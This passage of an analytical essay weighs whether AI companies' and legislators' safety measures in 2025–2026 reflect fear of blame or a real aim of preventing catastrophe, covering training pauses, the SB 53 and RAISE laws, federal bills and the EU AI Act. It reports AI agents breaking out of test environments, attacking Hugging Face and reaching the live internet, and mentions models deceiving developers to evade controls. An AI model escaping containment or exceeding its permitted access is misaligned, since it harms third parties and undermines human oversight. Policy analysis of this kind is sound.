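*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that an early version of the filters made the model about 24% more expensive to run and led it to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. Later versions were cheaper. Fear of blame could also explain the filters, because if someone did use Claude to make a weapon, investigators would trace it to Anthropic through the chat logs. But a company that feared only blame would be tempted to put off adding them, since an attack in any given year is unlikely and the filters cost money every day.

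In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. *Time* reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this commitment, partly because it saw little benefit in stopping alone while competitors carried on. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 policy on severe risks, also allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival. Someone who cared only about preventing catastrophe might adopt the same rule, because filtering one model does little good when anyone can use an unfiltered one. But each company can then cite the others as its reason for relaxing.

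Anthropic did hold to another limit at considerable risk to its business. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that the company drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, although it had a contract worth up to $200 million, and the department declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department almost immediately, and said that its terms included similar protections. However, Anthropic's bans had as much to do with moral objection as with preventing catastrophe.

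#### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic had disclosed in 2025 that spies and criminals had used earlier Claude models in cyberattacks, but it now feared attacks on a larger scale. The company gave up revenue by not selling the model to everyone, though outsiders cannot say how much, since the selected organisations could become paying customers and the restriction brought enormous publicity.

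Altman mocked the decision. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he compared it to building a bomb and then selling people a $100 million bomb shelter, and said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases. Less than five months later, OpenAI said that its own Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The danger is probably real, since OpenAI adopted much the same precaution despite having a competitor's incentive to call the danger exaggerated. But by then OpenAI had also suffered an embarrassing incident of its own.

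#### Weaknesses in cryptography

The companies' treatment of cryptography is a better test, because they handled two sets of findings differently within a few months. In July 2026 Anthropic published attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Claude Mythos Preview had helped to find both attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes them in detail and notes that neither affected systems in use.

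The later findings did concern systems in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that the two companies' researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but that finding them early would give defenders time to act. They also promised to move their own systems to newer cryptography by the middle of 2027, years earlier than planned.

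The companies published the harmless attacks and withheld the dangerous ones, as we would expect if they wanted to prevent harm. A company's lawyers would recommend the same, since everyone would know whom to blame if criminals used a published method. The companies gave up some scientific credit but continued the research, and they endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

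It is hard to tell whether the companies acted before the publicity. The government announced the discoveries on 2 December, three days before the statement. The companies said they had told the government promptly, but they are keeping the exact dates of discovery secret. This may keep useful information from attackers, but it also prevents anyone else from checking how prompt the companies were.

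### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a mixed case because they followed real incidents but were meant to prevent much worse ones. In July, thousands of OpenAI's *agents*, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a closed test environment. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and paused some training for two weeks.

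OpenAI explained the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), citing the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking. Its *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during the development of any model at that level, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. So OpenAI had accepted the principle before it had an embarrassing incident to respond to. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds conditions for halting development in other companies' policies too.

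The order of events suggests that the attack mattered more at first. The pause began in late July, but OpenAI did not determine that Astra might be Critical until 7 August. Politicians were also paying attention. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article reproduced by the office of Rep. Lieu, describes incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, as well as a push in Congress for an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

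OpenAI did give something up. After the two weeks ended, it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, though smaller-scale training continued. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The company wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figure.

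#### The September incident

On 20 September an agent OpenAI was training, which was supposed to work with a stored copy of the web, reached the real internet. It had access to the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Nobody appears to have been hurt. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

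The incident embarrassed OpenAI, but it also exposed a flaw in the company's safety case. OpenAI wrote in a report quoted by IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) that the safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The agent had just reached it, two months after the Hugging Face attack and a month after OpenAI announced better security. A company that cared only about preventing catastrophe would have had good reason to stop.

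OpenAI also said that before resuming it would need evidence that it had closed the gap and further attempts by its own testers to break out. As with a drug regulator that says in advance what result would be enough, this makes it less likely that the caution was only for show. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the new defences. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. In November OpenAI was still running frontier training without live internet access, so the tighter rules were at least still in place after the first weeks following the headlines.

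Blame was plainly a concern too. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September, apparently before anyone else had reported it, but the research firm Transluce had said that week that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the same weekend. Since July the company had admitted to dozens of other incidents, including attacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia. After that, OpenAI would have found it very hard to defend hiding another escape.

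Three days after the disclosure, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at its tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for avoiding unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Delaying a finished model costs more than delaying an experiment, so the delay is stronger evidence of sincerity than the statements that accompanied it. The timing was convenient, though, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement.

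Altman wanted rivals to slow down as well. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that he had suggested a joint pause to staff earlier that month, after resignations and public warnings from former researchers. OpenAI did not require anyone else to join its own September pause. But the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Pausing training costs less when paying customers can use the machines, although there is no evidence that this influenced the decision.

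OpenAI also describes a pause that no outsider seems to have prompted. In a post about models that work for long periods, OpenAI says it noticed unwanted behaviour during limited internal use, suspended access, wrote new tests and restored access after improving the safeguards. We know about this only because OpenAI disclosed it. Still, a company that acted only under public pressure would have had little reason to suspend a model that the public could not use.

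### Whether the warnings are marketing

Altman's joke about the bomb shelter is a version of the common charge that AI companies talk about danger to advertise how powerful their products are. Serazio (2026) argues in a Fortune commentary, *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, that warnings of extinction can serve this purpose. The timing sometimes invites suspicion. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public within two weeks in June 2026.

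A related charge is that the warnings protect the leading companies from competition. If governments believe that only a few careful companies can handle powerful AI, they may write rules that smaller companies cannot afford to follow. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made this charge against Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported a California law that exempted smaller developers, and that start-ups were among its most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

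The companies answer the marketing charge by saying that they mean their warnings. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. One of Anthropic's alignment leads responded that the company really does believe AI could kill everyone, and personally estimated the chance at over 10% in the next decade. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese account of a discussion among TechCrunch editors, reports both statements. The second statement would help a plaintiff suing Anthropic, so if Viscusi is right, a company worried mainly about lawsuits should have told its staff not to share such estimates.

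There is other evidence of sincerity. In February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded and years before it had anything to sell, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. One of the TechCrunch editors pointed out that the recent incidents do not look like polished publicity. OpenAI's agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users, which is unlikely to attract customers, even if breaking into a system makes an agent sound powerful.

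Another editor argued that the warnings can be sincere and still be good for business, and this seems right. We therefore learn little about motive from the warnings and should look instead at what the companies give up.

Anthropic's prospectus, which mentioned "existential risks to humanity", is a good example of a warning that did the company almost no harm. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) points out that securities law requires companies to tell investors what could go wrong, and that shareholders can sue over a serious risk that a company left out. The passage therefore protects Anthropic from blame whether or not its executives worry about extinction. Investors bought $81.3 billion of shares anyway, and the price rose 17% on the first day.

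Coxon's resignation is more informative because he gave up his job, but it is evidence of his own beliefs, not the company's. If anything, it counts against the company, because he left over precautions he thought were inadequate. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a wider split between Anthropic and the AI safety movement that helped to create it.

The day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed a joint statement against the company. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists Nobel and Turing prize winners among the signatories, along with Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Beff Jezos, the pseudonym of a well-known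 campaigner for faster AI development. People who want AI to slow down and people who want it to speed up presumably disagree about whether Anthropic's warnings are true, but both can object to a company that keeps building the technology it warns about.

Anthropic has long replied that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that it is better for developers who worry about safety to be at the front. That could be true, but it would justify almost any release that isn't reckless, and it supports the course that is also most profitable. The argument would be more convincing if Anthropic said in advance what evidence would make it stop even while its rivals continued, a commitment it abandoned in February.

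## Apply the tests to AI laws

A legislature can bind every developer in its territory at once, so Anthropic's argument that one company achieves little by stopping alone applies less to legislatures. But legislators answer to voters, who have already heard of people harmed by AI. If legislators passed AI laws only because they feared blame, we would expect them to act on those harms and neglect disasters that have not happened.

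Six American measures differ in the harm they name, what happened beforehand and what they can stop:

| Measure | Harm it names | What came before it | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (federal, May 2025) | Intimate images published without consent, real or AI-made | Fake nudes of schoolgirls | Publication of the images |
| SB 243 (California, October 2025) | Self-harm and sexual content in conversations with companion chatbots | Suicides of teenagers | Some chatbot behaviour |
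| SB 1047 (California, vetoed September 2024) | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | No AI disaster | Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
| SB 53 (California, September 2025) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | No AI disaster | No model directly |
| RAISE Act (New York, December 2025) | The same as SB 53 | No AI disaster | No model directly |
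| SB 315 (Illinois, July 2026) | Much the same as SB 53 | Models with new hacking abilities, but no disaster | No model directly |

### Laws with victims people can name

In 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used AI to turn an ordinary photograph of her into a fake nude and shared it. Her family spent months trying to get the images off Snapchat, and succeeded only after Senator Ted Cruz intervened. Cruz then sponsored the Take It Down Act, which the House passed by 409 votes to 2. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images, and since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

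California's SB 243 followed the death of Sewell Setzer, whose mother campaigned for it. Companies that run companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured when a company breaks the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

Both laws fit the prediction that visible harm leads to restrictions, but a legislator who cared only about the victims would have voted for them too. Many people also think publishing a fake nude of a child is wrong in itself, and large platforms supported the Take It Down Act, so legislators risked little by voting for it.

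The subjects of state AI laws are more informative than any single statute. In 2025, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Most state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. ZwillGen (2025), another law firm, also lists companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. Only the governors of California and New York signed comprehensive laws on catastrophic risk in 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state to adopt one. California's law, SB 53, was one of more than a dozen AI laws the state enacted in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

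That is roughly what blame avoidance predicts, but the count exaggerates the neglect. A few companies build nearly all frontier models, and most of the American ones are based in California, so one law there can reach them. But fake nudes and biased hiring software can come from anywhere. A politician may also care about both kinds of harm. Senator Adam Schiff wants the government to license advanced models, and he also co-sponsored a bill to protect children from chatbots (Office of Sen. John Curtis, *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks*).

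### What counts as a catastrophe

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Californian act. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of these ways:

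- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

Fifty serious injuries is a low threshold for a catastrophe, since one bad train crash can cause more. An earlier draft required more than 100, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

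The list of causes is better evidence of motive than the number is. If a popular chatbot contributed to 60 separate suicides, voters would be furious, but the deaths would not meet the definition because they did not come from a single incident. Legislators trying to avoid blame for AI deaths would have had little reason to leave those out. They instead listed engineered weapons and escaped models, which had not yet killed anyone.

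SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework* that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. The act protects employees who report serious dangers.

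Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law and requires identical frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But developers get only 72 hours to report most incidents, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Both states require developers to report imminent danger within 24 hours, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later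 ones.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and adds a duty that the other two states don't impose. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains.

### Acting before a disaster

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, when no AI system had caused anything like a catastrophe. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The bill would have required safeguards and outside audits and prohibited companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

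This counts against the idea that legislators act only to avoid blame, because none of them was about to lose a seat for failing to regulate a model that did not exist. Public demand is a better rival explanation, since several polls found that Californians favoured the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" (quoted in California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025), but objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. His decision also resembles the official's decision to approve the virus experiment. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the bill and would have noticed immediately if he had signed it, while nobody could say whose life it would save.

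The laws that followed were much weaker. SB 53 does not ban releasing a dangerous model, and legislators dropped a plan to require audits from 2030. New York also weakened its bill, the RAISE Act. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the version first passed allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. That version also barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a ban the final law omits. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the move from liability towards transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

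Legislators were therefore willing to act before a disaster, but the parts that would have cost companies the most did not become law. These laws are weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe because they cost little, as did the ban on CFCs in spray cans. Still, a governor who was honestly unsure how dangerous the models were might reasonably have asked for information before limiting them.

### The federal proposals of 2026

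Opinion in Washington began to change before the worst incidents. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, dates the shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities. Until then, Bullock writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the Trump administration had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security and trying to override state safety laws. The announcement revealed a new danger but involved no victims, so the shift looks more like a response to risk than to blame.

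Judging a bill's motive by its timing alone can mislead. Two bills were introduced on 23 July, three days after OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. One would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm". Its sponsors cited the attack, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The other was the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that its core came from the Great American AI Act, a draft the two had published seven weeks earlier.

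Another bill responded to a warning rather than an accident. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response. The bill would have a federal centre track how well AI systems can do AI research. This precaution is modest, but it addresses a danger that has not yet harmed anyone.

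By September the incidents had become part of the argument. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that two senators were pressing their leaders for a vote on an AI bill. The next day a bipartisan House group called for urgent action, which Common Dreams reported under a headline that began "We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike".

Schiff gave reasons of both kinds in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He wrote that he had been hearing about an existential threat to humanity for years, and that developers had lately lost control of AI agents. He also asked whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel" and recalled its failure to regulate social media. A politician might write this out of fear of being blamed for another such failure, or simply to avoid repeating it.

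#### What each proposal could block

By early December, Congress had three main proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Status on 4 December 2026 | What the government could block | Who would test models |
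|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Revised in November | Dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Introduced on 3 December | Any advanced model without approval for release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft | Models that fail federal standards or seem unacceptably dangerous, and growth in abilities beyond a set rate | Government staff inside the companies |

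The July version of FRONTIER already allowed the government to suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. It would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the November revision instead set a minimum that states could exceed, and added a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. Obernolte has not formally backed the new version.

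Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would put into law something close to what the Trump administration already does. SAFE AI goes further. It would let a federal agency limit how quickly a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight, which could effectively ban fully automated AI research.

That power is the best evidence in these bills of a wish to prevent catastrophe. No runaway cycle of self-improvement has hurt anybody yet, whereas a limit on hacking agents responds to attacks that have already happened. The measure would also cost some of the country's most valuable companies a great deal. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. Legislators who expect a disaster within a year or two would presumably want a faster timetable, unless they think the new agency could not be ready sooner.

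Some evidence also supports blame avoidance. A member of Congress who sponsors a strict bill can point to it after a disaster, even if it never gets a vote. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. None of the three main proposals had become law by early December, and only SAFE AI had a Republican sponsor. Introducing a bill imposes no costs on the companies, so it reveals less about a legislator's priorities than passing one would.

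The incidents also gave legislators new evidence, because before July they could reasonably have doubted that an AI company would lose control of thousands of agents at once. We would therefore expect stricter proposals afterwards whether legislators were responding to that evidence or to the news coverage. And if voters want AI to slow down, as a poll published by the newsletter Transformer found, public demand could explain much of the legislative activity, even if legislators themselves were not trying to avoid blame or prevent a catastrophe.

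### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT and two years before leading AI researchers publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. The draft would ban a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments, and impose duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. People had already suffered comparable harms. Three months earlier, the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which tax officials, partly relying on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The Commission had begun work on the law before then, so the scandal cannot have prompted it.

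The draft contained almost nothing on models that could write poems, computer code and instructions for making poisons. After ChatGPT appeared, the EU "scrambled to modify" the act, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The final version, in force since August 2024, adds duties for general-purpose models and stricter ones for those with *systemic risk*. It presumes such risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

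ChatGPT was a success, not a disaster, so fear of blame for past harm does not explain the change well. It drew public attention to AI, but it was also good evidence that general-purpose models had become powerful. In late 2023, France and Germany, which had promising AI companies, tried to weaken the new duties.

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order the developer to withdraw a model. California, New York and Illinois gave their officials no comparable power to take a model off the market.

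The EU delayed other parts of the act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, most of which were due in August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to move the deadline to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. They also agreed to ban AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, after an outcry over fake nudes that users had made with the chatbot Grok.

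The new ban fits the pattern of visible harm, but the delay does not. If officials protected themselves only against harm with identifiable victims, they would have postponed the rules on catastrophic risks and kept the rules protecting job applicants and borrowers on schedule. One explanation is that the technical standards for high-risk uses were not ready. Officials may also have listened to whoever complained most, since thousands of European businesses would have had to follow the high-risk rules, while the rules on systemic risk mostly affect a few American companies.

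### Whether publication makes anyone safer

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require companies to write things down, publish them and report what went wrong. These duties could prevent disasters, or they could mainly help people work out afterwards who was responsible.

The argument that these laws help prevent catastrophes is that a company has to think about a danger to publish a plan for it, and has to follow the plan once the law makes it binding. Rivals, researchers and journalists can find the plan's weaknesses before anyone is hurt. California's officials also receive summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, which the public may never hear about. Audits strengthen this argument. Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois law as a move from asking companies to document how they manage risk to making them show that their procedures work.

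However, most of the reporting duties begin too late. A law meant to prevent catastrophes should put at least as much weight on near misses as on actual harm, but under California's SB 53, a theft of a model or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was physically hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the attack would probably not have counted unless the agents had deceived OpenAI in this way.

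The Great American AI Act did better on this point because its definition of an incident did not require actual harm. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the definition left out deception by the model.

The fines are also tiny relative to revenue. Even the smallest company with the full set of duties under SB 53 takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. Only the state's attorney general can seek the fines, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the same is true in New York and Illinois. By contrast, people injured by violations of SB 243 can sue the company themselves.

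Another problem is that SB 53 punishes companies for breaking their own promises, so the safest legal course is to promise less. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need permission. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic abandoned its commitment to pause, and the law did nothing to prevent it. Auditors in Illinois will have the same problem, because a company can fully comply with a weak framework. The law firm Akerman says the disclosure rules leave the public to judge, on the principle of "buyer beware".

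The state laws therefore probably do more to inform officials and establish responsibility than to reduce danger directly. Legislators may not have been only protecting themselves from blame, because officials who knew little about the technology would need information before they could write stricter rules. SB 53 also requires an annual review of which models and companies it should cover. The strongest sign that the laws did more than protect legislators would be a state using the reports to impose a limit that companies opposed. In November 2026 Californian officials proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, but the state had not yet adopted either.

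The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has used its existing powers to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI. The investigation began in summer 2026, and the FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

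The investigation is a clearer case of looking for someone to hold responsible, since it followed publicised incidents and concerns possible violations of existing law. It could still make the companies safer. Anthropic said the investigation might lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. A $1 million fine would be unlikely to have those effects.

The FTC's powers suit some dangers better than others. The agency can act against deceptive practices, such as a company exaggerating its safeguards, but a company that openly admits its model might escape hasn't deceived anyone. The agency could instead call the release unfair. It would then have to show that the release caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and that the benefits did not outweigh the injury. That is much easier to show for a chatbot that has already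 harmed its users than for a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe.

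## Judge whether blame-driven caution lowers existential risk

One LessWrong commenter conjectured that fear of blame might be enough to guard against some kinds of existential risk. This requires four conditions to hold at once, and in AI they hold for only some of the dangers. Fear of blame probably makes a company better at containing AI agents after some have escaped. It protects much less against dangers that cause no embarrassing accidents first, and it can lead to rules that make those dangers worse.

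### Four conditions

Blame-driven caution can lower existential risk only if the dangerous activity also causes smaller harms that people can see. If an activity causes no harm before a catastrophe that kills everyone, officials who fear blame have no reason to restrict it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that if lesser and existential catastrophes are correlated, reducing the risk of lesser ones should also reduce existential risk.

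Small harms may be a poor guide to large ones, though. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), AI incidents appear to be getting rarer relative to AI use, while the largest loss a single incident can cause appears to be rising. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false AI search results that it blamed for lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. If voters mainly notice how often AI goes wrong, they could become less worried while the risk of a catastrophe grows.

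Blame-driven caution lowers existential risk only if the safeguards against small harms also work against catastrophe. After the suicides of teenagers, Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats, which does nothing to stop an AI agent from hacking its way out of a test environment. OpenAI's response to the attack on Hugging Face is more promising, because a more secure test environment would also help contain a more dangerous model. Gabriel Weil proposes measuring this overlap as an *elasticity* in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The elasticity is 1 if precautions that halve the expected small harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%.

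The rules also have to cover everyone who could cause the catastrophe, including armed forces, foreign companies and people who download an AI model and run it themselves. A drug regulator can protect its own country's patients from a bad drug even if other countries sell it, but an engineered virus or an AI system beyond human control would cross borders.

Finally, humanity has to survive the first failure. Blame works by trial and error. After an accident, people find out who was responsible, and others become more careful. American nuclear regulators could learn from Three Mile Island because the accident hurt hardly anyone.

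The best evidence of blame-driven caution comes from medicine, where it matters least for existential risk because hardly any drug could threaten humanity's survival. Such caution is more likely to lower existential risk in pathogen research, because laboratory workers catch ordinary infections, and the filters and airlocks that guard against those also contain a pandemic strain.

### An invented example with five projects

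Suppose that five AI projects each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

A government then adopts a rule that halves the risk at four of the projects. The fifth is abroad, where the rule doesn't apply, so the total risk falls to 5.9%. But suppose two of the four move abroad to escape the rule, and are run so much less carefully there that the risk at each rises to 4%. The total risk is then 11.5%, higher than with no rule.

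| What happens | Risk at each of the five projects | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2%, 2%, 2%, 2%, 2% | 9.6% |
| The rule halves the risk at four | 1%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 2% | 5.9% |
| One of those four leaves | 1%, 1%, 1%, 4%, 2% | 8.7% |
| Two of those four leave | 1%, 1%, 4%, 4%, 2% | 11.5% |
| All four stay, but the rule halves only small harms, with an elasticity of 0.2 | 1.8%, 1.8%, 1.8%, 1.8%, 2% | 8.9% |

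The rule still helps if one project leaves. If two leave, it does more harm than good once the risk at each exceeds about 3%. Even if none leave, a rule aimed at small harms achieves little when the elasticity is low.

How likely companies are to leave is disputed. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that research usually doesn't move when one country restricts it, because most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and these clusters are hard to rebuild elsewhere. Russia and China approved COVID-19 vaccines before Western countries did, but according to the article, those vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West. Leading AI models also need huge numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so governments could track the chips.

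The article acknowledges that researchers can work on AI remotely and send a finished system anywhere, and that copying a technology is much easier than inventing it. It also cites the Soviet Union, which signed treaties against biological weapons but kept developing them.

AI also already has a second cluster, in China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Abiri concludes that countries gain little by giving up safety for a lead that will disappear within months. That seems right, but the narrow gap also means that an American rule would leave very capable competitors uncovered unless China adopted a similar one. Total risk could rise even if no company moved, because customers and investors could switch to projects the rule doesn't cover.

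#### When one failure is too many

In its study of technologies that people held back, AI Impacts argues that the risks of past technologies mostly grew with the amount that people built. Someone who worries about nuclear waste, for example, will probably think two power plants are about twice as bad as one. But a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. In that case, AI Impacts argues, even norms and regulations as effective as those that restrained nuclear power would not be adequate.

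A country that builds a tenth as many reactors avoids roughly nine-tenths of the danger, but the risk from AI may not fall proportionally in this way. If the rule in the example made four projects perfectly safe, the fifth would still have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it ran that risk every year, the chance of a catastrophe within thirty years would be about 45%.

### What general caution could still achieve

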